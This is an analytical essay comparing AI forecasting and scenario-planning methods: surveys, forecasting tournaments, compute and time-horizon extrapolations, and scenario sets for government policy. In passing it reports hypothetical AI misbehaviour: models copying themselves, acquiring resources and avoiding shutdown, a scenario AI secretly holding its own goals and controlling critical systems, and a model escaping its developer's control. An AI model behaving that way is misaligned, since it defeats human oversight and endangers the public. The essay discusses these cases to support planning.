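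A government therefore can't rely on either median to tell whether it has ten years to negotiate a treaty. It can learn that researchers as a group don't rule out an early arrival, and that their views can change quickly. The median for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

The answers about takeoff bear more directly on the choice between A and B, and they are just as sensitive to wording. Respondents read an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median estimates were only 20% for a dramatic speed-up in global technology within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 10% for AI being vastly better than people at every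 profession by then. These answers fall on both sides of the 25% threshold from the worked example, so an official could support either strategy by choosing which question to cite.

Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed its extinction questions. Framing does change the answers, but more than a third of respondents gave at least a 10% chance under every version. Respondents also broadly agreed that research on reducing AI risks deserves higher priority, a recommendation that is useful under almost any strategy.

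### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Superforecasters have a forecasting record, which most AI researchers lack, but few superforecasters know the technology. In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological weapons, nuclear war and other large risks for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament was meant to test whether the two groups could learn from each other.

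The tournament ran until October and had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. After that, the organisers combined these into mixed teams, and in the last stage participants read the arguments of another team. They could revise their forecasts along the way, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations.

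The institute could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so it also paid them for predicting what other participants would say, hoping that this skill is an early sign of reliability. The people who were best at it gave lower estimates of every risk. This is mildly reassuring at most, since someone can be very good at guessing colleagues' opinions about extinction without knowing anything about the subject.

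The institute published the main results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A catastrophe here means that at least 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The first column of the last row gives the AI experts' median.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
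| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some participants later blamed the format, in which they argued mainly through written comments. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may also have been unusual. About 42% of the expert group had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

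A better format did little to narrow the disagreement, though. In the institute's 2023 study of worried participants and sceptics, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They talked on video calls and could summarise each other's arguments well. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the worried group's median fell only from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even the worried group's small change owed little to the debate. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

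The low estimates also deserve some suspicion. When the institute surveyed the general public, people who answered in odds ("1 in ...") gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A staff member thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could explain a tenfold difference.

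These estimates can help a funder divide money between AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They are much less useful for choosing between paths, because each one averages over everything the world might do about AI. The gap between the groups matters more when a precaution has serious downsides. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of losing most of humanity was 1% or 25%. That seems right for safety testing, but a worldwide halt lasting decades would delay many benefits and could fail in dangerous ways. Someone who puts the risk at 0.38% could reasonably reject such a halt, while someone who puts it at 25% supports it.

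### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament recorded opinions a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and they soon became outdated. In November 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys the same people roughly every month for three years. *Introducing LEAP* describes three groups of forecasters, which at launch comprised 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. According to the working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute wants to know what these groups believe and why.

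The 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Fewer than half came from computer science or industry, so the median expert forecast is not a measure of what AI developers expect. The mix may suit questions about the economy or regulation better than questions about the next generation of models.

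Each wave has a theme. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports answers to questions chosen to test whether AI systems that improve AI could set off an explosion of capabilities. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. The next wave, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers life expectancy and other possible benefits. A government weighing a slowdown needs estimates of both the risks and the benefits.

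The same people answer repeatedly, so a change in the results usually means they have changed their minds. The institute reported one such change in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panelists twice rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

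The same wave included a question about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all economically useful non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The median expert date was 2050 and the median superforecaster date was 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups considered only 80% likely. Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by around 2057. Superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did, so a general belief in slow progress can't explain why superforecasters are less worried about it.

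The question also had an unusual resolution rule, which counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it has. This avoids the need for an agreed test, which doesn't exist, but it makes the forecast partly a prediction of what the panelists will think. Early on, the institute revised its report of another question of this kind after readers pointed out that it had misdescribed what the answers meant.

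A monthly panel is well suited to setting triggers, such as a rule that officials review their plans whenever the median date moves forward by five years. It is less useful as an early warning. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, so an official who waits for the panel's forecasts to change may wait too long.

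### Conditional forecasts

People who disagree about the risk can still agree on what evidence would change their minds. In the 2023 study, each participant estimated how likely some event was by 2030, and what they would think about the risk of existential catastrophe if it did or did not happen. The answers have to fit together. If $U$ is the catastrophe and $C$ is the event, then

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\neg C)\,P(U \mid \neg C).$$

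Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 25%, gives some encouraging event a 20% chance, and would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened. If it doesn't happen, her estimate must rise to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. A participant makes a mistake if she says that good news would reassure her a lot but its absence would not worry her at all.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. Their "value of information" is how much a person expects the answer to change her belief, not her decision. Their "value of discrimination" is how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people's beliefs. A finding that would change a forecast dramatically can still score badly if it is unlikely. The sceptics said that their estimate would rise from 0.1% to about 1% if METR or a similar group found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources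 and avoid shutdown. But they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, and without it their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question. The worried group would be reassured by years of progress without that finding, and the researchers expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

This question is also useful to a government because it concerns something that evaluators can look for and both sides take seriously. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities get far more attention but did poorly as cruxes. Another highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. That could be sensible deference to people who will have seen new evidence, but it doesn't help an official who wants to know what the evidence is.

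Forecasters can apply the same method to policies. Sarma and colleagues want them to estimate how AI's trajectory would change under different investment or diplomatic choices, and the Forecasting Research Institute's wave on major risks compared risks under different rates of AI progress. But a conditional forecast does not measure what a policy would cause. Suppose governments are equally likely to be cautious or reckless. Cautious governments sign a treaty 80% of the time and face a 3% risk, while reckless ones sign 20% of the time and face an 11% risk. The treaty itself has no effect. An accurate forecaster would still put the risk at 4.6% with a treaty and 9.4% without one, because governments that sign are probably cautious. An official who read the difference as the treaty's effect would wrongly conclude that it roughly halves the risk.

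The 2023 study gives a real example of this. A war between major powers was among the events that would most change the worried group's estimates. Karger thought such a war could raise the risk by accelerating investment in AI, but could also simply reveal how unstable the world is. Preventing the war would remove only the first effect. Forecasters can reduce the problem by describing the situation just before the decision and holding it fixed, so that the two forecasts differ only in the policy.

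### Models based on computing power

Surveys show what people believe but often not how they reached it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built a model in which readers could dispute each step. She treated the arrival of transformative AI as the moment when someone can afford enough computation to train it. The model works roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra used biology as a guide. If a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, it performs about $10^{24}$ in its first 30 years. Repeating the work of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history would take about $10^{41}$. Most of her probability lay in between, on estimates of what it would take to train a neural network comparable to the brain.
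2. Lower the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
3. Project how cheap computation will become and how much a developer will spend on one training run.
4. For each year, work out the probability that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount.

Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

A simplified version of the model shows which assumptions matter. Suppose the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, better algorithms halve the amount required every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years. These rates are close to Cotra's. Together they give 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year in the effective computation available, so a tenfold error in the estimated requirement moves the date by only about two and a half years. However, the biological estimates span 17 orders of magnitude, or more than 40 years.

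Cotra's model is most useful for the choice about speed. If an international agreement froze spending on training runs, the rate would fall to 0.8 doublings a year, and the remaining doublings would take about 1.6 times as long. The true delay would probably be longer, because researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms. Few other methods let a negotiator estimate how much time a particular restriction might add. But the model does not cover what anyone would do with the extra time, or which developer would be ahead.

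Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the approach to takeoff in 2023. He added a feedback loop that Cotra's model leaves out, in which progress speeds up as AI gets better at research. As AI takes over more tasks, companies invest more and research goes faster, which brings forward the next round of automation. He estimated a median of about three years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of it. This period starts earlier than the takeoff in the worked example, which begins at roughly human level. Someone choosing between A and B still needs this kind of estimate, since three years leaves some time to fix problems but probably not enough to build new institutions. The estimate depends heavily on how much more computation the last 80% of tasks requires, which nobody has measured. Sarma and colleagues recommend that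 independent groups test such models as rigorously as climate models.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

Forecasters can use time horizons to start from what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI agent. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to how long the tasks take people. The agent's 80% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 80%. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

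An extrapolation also needs a doubling time and a finish line. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, used the finish line *Automated Coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median guess was that this takes an 80% horizon of one year. He estimated that the horizon doubles every 4 months, and Eli Lifland estimated 4.5 months. Their earlier median had been 5.5. If the horizon is now $h$, the finish line is $H$ and the doubling time is $d$, the wait is

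$$t = d \,\log_2 (H/h).$$

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 3.1 hours to 2,000 takes 9.3 doublings. At 4 months each, they take about 37 months, so the horizon reaches a working year in June 2029. The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions, starting from the same date, 8 May 2026. In the last row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Doubling time | 8 hours | One working year | Three working years |
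|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | December 2026 | August 2030 | May 2031 |
| 4.5 months | November 2026 | November 2029 | June 2030 |
| 4 months | October 2026 | June 2029 | December 2029 |
| 4 months, then shrinking | October 2026 | June 2028 | August 2028 |

The assumptions hardly change the date for an eight-hour horizon, but the dates for a one-year horizon are more than two years apart, and the shape of the curve matters almost as much as the doubling time. The curve in the last row has the strange result that the horizon would become infinite in September 2029, because doubling times that keep shrinking by 10% add up to only 40 months. The horizon chosen as the finish line is even less certain. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a 4-month doubling time, that judgement alone makes the date about six months earlier.

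LEAP's forecasters expected much slower progress. The median expert predicted that an AI would reach the eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Most of the survey period had passed before METR published the Mythos result, but even from the old figure of 1.5 hours, a doubling time between 4 and 5.5 months gives a date between February and May 2027. So the panelists must have expected the trend to slow a good deal.

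Software may also be a poor guide to other work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers evaluate AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from across the labour market. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The researchers found steady improvement across many kinds of work and little sign of sudden jumps. If the trend continues, AI will complete most such tasks at minimally sufficient quality 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

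A steady rise of this kind favours strategy B, because people get some warning before AI takes over their work. It is weaker evidence about takeoff, because AI could speed up its own development through coding and AI research alone while progress in the average office job stayed gradual.

Horizon trends are most useful for timing precautions inside AI companies. For example, Sarma and colleagues use multiweek software projects as a trigger. On the 4-month and 4.5-month trends, AI would reach an 80% horizon of two working weeks in late 2027 or early 2028, so a company could work backwards from then to decide when its monitoring has to be ready. The trends don't measure whether an AI that works alone for two weeks will do what its users want.

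### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project bases its dates partly on METR's trend but became dissatisfied with relying on it alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and that possibly no finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026 they therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster those companies' software engineers work with AI than without it.

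They prefer uplift, and give a simple version of the method. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is now $u$ and an Automated Coder corresponds to $u^*$, the wait is

$$t = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u^*-1}{u-1}\right).$$

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a finish line of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

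The choice of finish line matters much less here than it does with time horizons, since using the full model's median of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months. The present uplift is a larger source of uncertainty. METR measured it at between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study, but thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated it at 4 on average in an internal survey in April 2026. With the other two inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. Properly measuring how much AI speeds up engineers could therefore resolve a difference of more than a year and a half between forecasts, and the companies already have most of the data.

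The doubling time comes partly from the same employees' estimates, which rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies a doubling about every two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend. They argue that employees who always exaggerate by the same amount would not distort the growth rate much. Kokotajlo still chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

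The full model follows the compute-based tradition. It projects *effective compute*, meaning computing power adjusted for better software, and uses time horizons, uplift or revenue to estimate how much an Automated Coder needs. Automation then speeds up software progress, which raises effective compute further, much as in Davidson's model. The August revision also accounts for a company having to train a new model before it benefits from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

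All three measures gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues took as a somewhat encouraging sign. It is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the measures feed into the same model and the same people chose the inputs. Each author gave the measures different weights and then made an overall forecast:

| Automated Coder arrives by | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
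|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters agree about the near future but differ widely about later years. All of them gave at least a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027, which is enough reason to prepare emergency measures. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would almost certainly come too late to shape how companies automate their research, whereas under Lifland's it might still come in time. Forecasters who share a model and its data can therefore give a government different advice about long projects.

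Their forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so they show roughly how long governments have if nobody slows down, but not how likely a slowdown is. The dates can also change within a few months. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to new METR estimates with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which forecast that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 and called for an industry-wide pause. The forecast explains the urgency, but the case for a pause also depends on their view that companies are not on track to align such a system. The AI Futures Model produces dates and speeds, so their view on alignment has to come from other research.

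## Preparing for several futures: scenario sets, role-play and robust strategies

Forecasts of advanced AI can differ by decades even when the forecasters share a model. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, treats this disagreement as a reason not to rely on a single predicted future. AI researchers' forecasts differ so widely that most of them must be wrong. Trained forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened before, but there is no record of how often civilisations survive building transformative AI. The group therefore recommends supplementing forecasting with *scenario planning*, in which planners describe several plausible futures and check how each strategy would perform in all of them.

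METR's measurements have made some futures that looked plausible in 2023 much harder to believe. *AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) therefore seems to go too far in arguing that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues take the more defensible position that forecasts carry real information, especially about computing power and investment, and that planners should use it to decide which scenarios to prepare for. Planners can prepare for a scenario without agreeing on how likely it is, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan.

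### From uncertainties to stories

Planners begin with the features of the future that matter most and that they know least about. The economist Anton Korinek varied only when AGI arrives: in about five years, in about 20 years, or not in the foreseeable future. Anthropic varied only how hard it is to make AI safe. Convergence Analysis combined the two sets of scenarios into a grid of nine futures to show what each set misses alone. Most people would probably prefer AGI in 20 years rather than five if making it safe is hard, but they might prefer five if it is easy, because the benefits would come sooner.

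The number of combinations in a scenario grid grows quickly as features are added. Hua and Belfield, who studied European competition law, had 486 combinations and examined most features one at a time. Kilian and colleagues had 14 features and more than 15 million combinations, so they surveyed experts about each feature and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers. As Convergence Analysis points out, those four scenarios predict the future only as well as the experts do, which is a problem for anyone who took up scenarios because they distrusted expert forecasts.

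The Government Office for Science relied more on judgement. It built its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts, in four steps:

1. Choose the uncertainties that are both important and unresolved. The officials chose capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics.
2. Define two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
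3. Check every outcome against every other and discard combinations that don't make sense. Thirteen survived, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.
4. Write a full account of each.

The June 2026 update has six uncertainties because the officials separated job losses from adoption. People can use AI widely without losing work to it. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. A high score for distribution means many companies compete and the public can afford the best systems, and a high score for security means AI stays under control and causes little harm.

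| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The most useful comparisons are between scenarios with the same technology. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, firms automate whole roles, and unemployment rises to recession levels. An employment ministry therefore couldn't use a forecast of AI capability alone to determine how many people will need help.

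The set is less helpful for choosing between slowing AI down and fixing problems step by step. Take-Off is the only scenario with very rapid progress, and in it the leading AI system has secretly acquired goals of its own and controls critical systems. No scenario combines rapid progress with good security, so a reader can't tell how much of the danger comes from speed. A reader also can't isolate the effect of cooperation, because it is strong only in scenarios where AI systems are safe. Five stories can't cover every combination, but the missing ones matter most for an international agreement.

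The officials left out any response by the UK government so that a department could add its own policy and see what difference it makes. Other governments do act in the stories. Allies agree on safety standards in Augmented Growth, and in Take-Off the United States merges its leading companies into a public-private partnership. The design therefore suits British officials better than American ones, who would first have to remove their own government's decisions from the plot.

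A department stress-tests a policy by checking where it would fail in each of the five futures. Suppose a health service plans to rely on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. In Open Frontier, these models are cheap and nearly as good as the best, but attackers use them too, so the service needs a larger security budget. In Transformation Economy, they are about 18 months behind the best systems, which may be good enough for a hospital. In Take-Off, the notable developers have stopped releasing them, so the service would need another supplier. The plan can still work, but only with the larger security budget and another supplier, which the planners might have missed if they had pictured only one future.

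The Government Office for Science also suggests working backwards from a future the country wants and testing how a sudden shock would disrupt a plan. All these exercises depend on the scenarios staying current. The lowest score on the capability scale describes AI that supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs by itself. After six months, that description is out of date at least in mathematics, where AI systems already solve famous open problems.

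### Stories that branch

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published the five scenarios by Özcan and colleagues. CFG's *The future of AI* sorts them by whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or progress levels off, and by whether one developer dominates or many compete. Each scenario splits into two endings.

CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether one developer is at least a year ahead. The team discarded any of the 512 possible sets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It grouped the rest into about ten stories, then revised them with comments from 20 outside experts. Pace and concentration are a simple guide to the five resulting scenarios, but the team didn't derive them from those two variables alone.

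In the Plateau scenario, for example, the split depends on whether one training run succeeds. By 2027 AI progress has stalled, and a company called FrontierAI bets on one last, enormous run. In "A bright winter", the run yields little, investors pull out, and cheap, modest AI tools spread through society at a pace people can handle. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds, and four months later a rival releases a similar model with open weights and safeguards that are supposed to resist tampering. Outsiders break the safeguards in December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Governments eventually ban the publication of large models, but they can't recall the copies already in circulation.

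A year-by-year story shows when a choice disappears, which a description of 2030 can't do as easily. In "Decentralised mayhem", a rule on open-weight models would have been useful only in the months before the safeguards failed, when governments were reluctant to act because their own public services relied on such models. But the plot includes the governments' mistakes. An official who wants to know whether compulsory testing would have prevented the disaster has to rewrite the story, and the answer will be whatever the person rewriting it chooses.

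More seriously, as CFG acknowledges, its scenarios leave out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It omitted this possibility "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse is more relevant to policy. That makes sense for finding weak points, but it makes a ban on open-weight models look better than it should, because the missing futures are the ones in which a ban would do the most harm for the least benefit. Plateau has also aged badly, since it has AI progress levelling off in late 2026. A later slowdown is still possible, and the British Slow Burn scenario has one after 2028.

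### Picking a robust strategy

A *robust strategy* does acceptably well across many plausible futures. The table below shows how to pick one, using three of the British scenarios and invented scores out of ten. Under "light rules", which is strategy B from the earlier example, companies deploy new systems and fix problems step by step. "Slow by agreement" is strategy A. Under "prepare to stop", development continues while the government sets up independent testing, monitors large data centres and gives itself the legal power to halt a dangerous project.

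| Policy | Slow Burn | Augmented Growth | Take-Off | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Prepare to stop | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Slow by agreement | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

Suppose most officials think Augmented Growth is the most likely future. Light rules would then be the obvious choice because they score 8 in that future, but they fail badly in Take-Off. If 5 is the lowest acceptable score, preparing to stop is the only robust policy, even though it isn't the best one in any of the three futures.

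Planners often use *regret* instead of a fixed pass mark. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the future that occurs. The largest regret is 6 points for light rules, 5 for slowing by agreement and 2 for preparing to stop. The two tests agree here, but a pass mark of 6 would reject all three policies, while comparing their largest regrets would still favour preparing to stop.

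The scores also depend on what planners count as success. Convergence Analysis distinguishes *threat models*, which describe how a catastrophe could happen, from *theories of victory*, which describe how the world could avoid one. It thinks theories of victory may be the better guide, because planning to reach one outcome is easier than planning to avoid many. It also wants a victory to last. A policy that holds the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year looks fine in a scenario that ends in 2030, because the total risk over four years is about 4%, but over a century the total would be 63%.

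### Playing the race out

In role-playing games, other people make the decisions that a scenario's writer would otherwise make for every government. Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games during the Cold War, remarked that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. A group of players with competing aims is more likely to come up with possibilities the writer would miss.

The best-known game about AI is *Intelligence Rising*. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams usually play as governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Larger groups can add Google or another company. A game takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened form. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that the creators had tried hard to shorten it further, but "it just doesn't work". They also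 made an online version, but found in-person games more instructive.

Facilitators of 43 games over four years saw some patterns recur. Races to build stronger AI destabilised the game world, and international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Companies and governments struggled to reconcile their interests. AI could also advance very suddenly, although the rules must explain much of this, since the designers decide what research leads to.

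The patterns are weak evidence about what real governments would do, although they are plausible and agree with much of the theory about arms races. A player acting as the president of the United States has no voters, no intelligence agencies and no career to lose, and has to compress years of diplomacy into an afternoon. People who sign up for a game about an AI race may also expect to race. The 43 games had similar rules, so they are not 43 independent observations. If the rules reward whoever gets to the strongest AI first, players will probably race every time, and the result will reflect the rules more than how the American or Chinese government would behave.

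A better test would change one rule and keep the others the same. For example, organisers could let players inspect each other's data centres in half of the games and see whether more agreements survive. The test would need many games, because with 21 of one kind and 22 of the other, a difference of less than about 30 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Games are better for training than for prediction. An official who has tried and failed to negotiate a pause in AI development in a game will probably ask better questions about the next proposal for one. Organisers can also look for sensible moves that no written scenario contains, which are useful even if they come up in only one game.

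### Combining scenarios with probabilities

In 2023 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that year's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They wanted to use scenarios to identify the important questions and to use forecasts to rank policies.

The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in the speed of takeoff and how much companies and countries cooperated. In "The Pause Perdures", society decides not to go far beyond the AI of 2023. In "Gatekeeper", an international body controls the only superintelligent system and shares its benefits. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", people hand more and more decisions to AI until life gets worse for reasons almost nobody understands. "Crash on Takeoff" ends with human extinction after a company secretly lets an AI improve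 itself. Experts then listed the developments that would push the world towards each future, and the group matched about 20 of the most important with policies. Finally, small teams estimated how likely the policies were, and how likely some of the developments were with and without them.

The organisers chose the four scenarios to be instructive, and participants didn't estimate how likely each one was. Participants did give a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. In one scenario humanity is extinct by then, and in another the population is falling sharply, so someone who treated the four as equally likely would rate the danger many times higher than the participants did.

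The policy that did best restricted how other software can call AI models, to stop a model from calling itself to improve the program that runs it. The median forecast was a 90% chance of this kind of self-improvement without the restriction and 67% with it. Adding export controls that would stop Americans from releasing powerful open-weight models lowered the figure to 60%. The participants gave the restriction only a 7% chance of adoption by 2027, and the two policies together 5%. A campaign that raised the restriction's chance of adoption by 10 percentage points would therefore lower the chance of self-improvement by 2.3 points, and the same increase for the two policies together would lower it by 3 points.

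Funders need this kind of calculation, but only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the results as authoritative. As with any conditional forecast, the difference between 90% and 67% may partly reflect other features of a world that adopts the policy. The results also give no basis for ranking software policies against hardware policies, because the organisers judged software policies by their effect on self-improvement and hardware policies by their effect on the number of leading AI developers. For instance, participants thought limits on computing power would raise the chance of more than ten leading developers from 51% to 68%.

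Politics was also hard to predict. The participants gave a 15% chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reports in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The participants also thought a limit on computing power by 2025 was three times as likely (30% against 10%) if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, meaning one that made a leader or senior minister of a major power publicly express concern. If they were right, people who want such a law should have a draft ready before a catastrophe happens.

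Later projects combined the two methods differently. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the same harms, such as a large economy becoming authoritarian, under each rate of AI progress, so the scenarios can be compared. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents two hopeful futures for 2035, one in which AI remains a tool and one in which defensive technology progresses faster. Foresight Institute and Metaculus published forecasting questions about milestones in both, so readers can track whether either future is getting closer.

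### Triggers

A robust strategy can take a lot of resources if it mainly guards against one bad future. The alternative is to start with a less demanding plan and change it if signs of that future appear. A *trigger* is an observable event, chosen in advance, that leads planners to reconsider a plan or puts a measure into effect.

The policy table shows how reliable a trigger has to be. Suppose a government begins with light rules and switches to slowing by agreement if a trigger warns of Take-Off. With perfect warnings, this plan would score 9, 8 and 7, the best result in every column. If the warning comes too late, the score in Take-Off is 1. The warning must come in time at least two times out of three for the plan's average score in Take-Off to match the 5 for preparing to stop. A false alarm in Augmented Growth would lower the score by 3 points, because the government would slow AI down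 unnecessarily. Negotiating an agreement between countries takes time, so the switch is realistic only if somebody has already done much of the preparation.

Sarma and colleagues advise matching each decision to the evidence that matters for it. Security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but governments need to build the insurance and retraining schemes beforehand. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, since stopping and starting is wasteful. They also think yearly reviews would be too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s.

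As of December 2026, AI has met the first of their two example triggers, multiweek software projects, on a loose reading but not clearly on a strict one. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. People would have needed far more than a few weeks. But Claude had a supervisor, and a translated program is easier to check than a newly designed one because the old version shows what the new one should do.

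METR's measurements don't settle it either, because the trigger doesn't specify a success rate. The Government Office for Science cites a 12-hour time horizon at 50% success in February 2026. If that horizon doubles every four months, it will reach two working weeks in about January 2027. On the same trend, the 80% horizon will take most of another year to get there.

The other trigger, the automation of more than half of AI research, is harder to check. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure, because coding is only part of research, and there is no agreed way to calculate the automated share of the whole. The companies are best placed to measure it. Sarma and colleagues want them to adopt a common standard, but recognise that no company is keen to go first, since the numbers could attract regulators or help competitors.

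Because of problems like these, they warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that its designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could foresee. They would have a trigger start a review and leave the response open. The evidence on software is already good enough to justify a review, since a review takes little effort. But a government under pressure can hold the review and do nothing. Where delay would be most dangerous, for example after a test shows that a model can escape its developer's control, it may be safer to commit in advance to a temporary halt and accept some false alarms.

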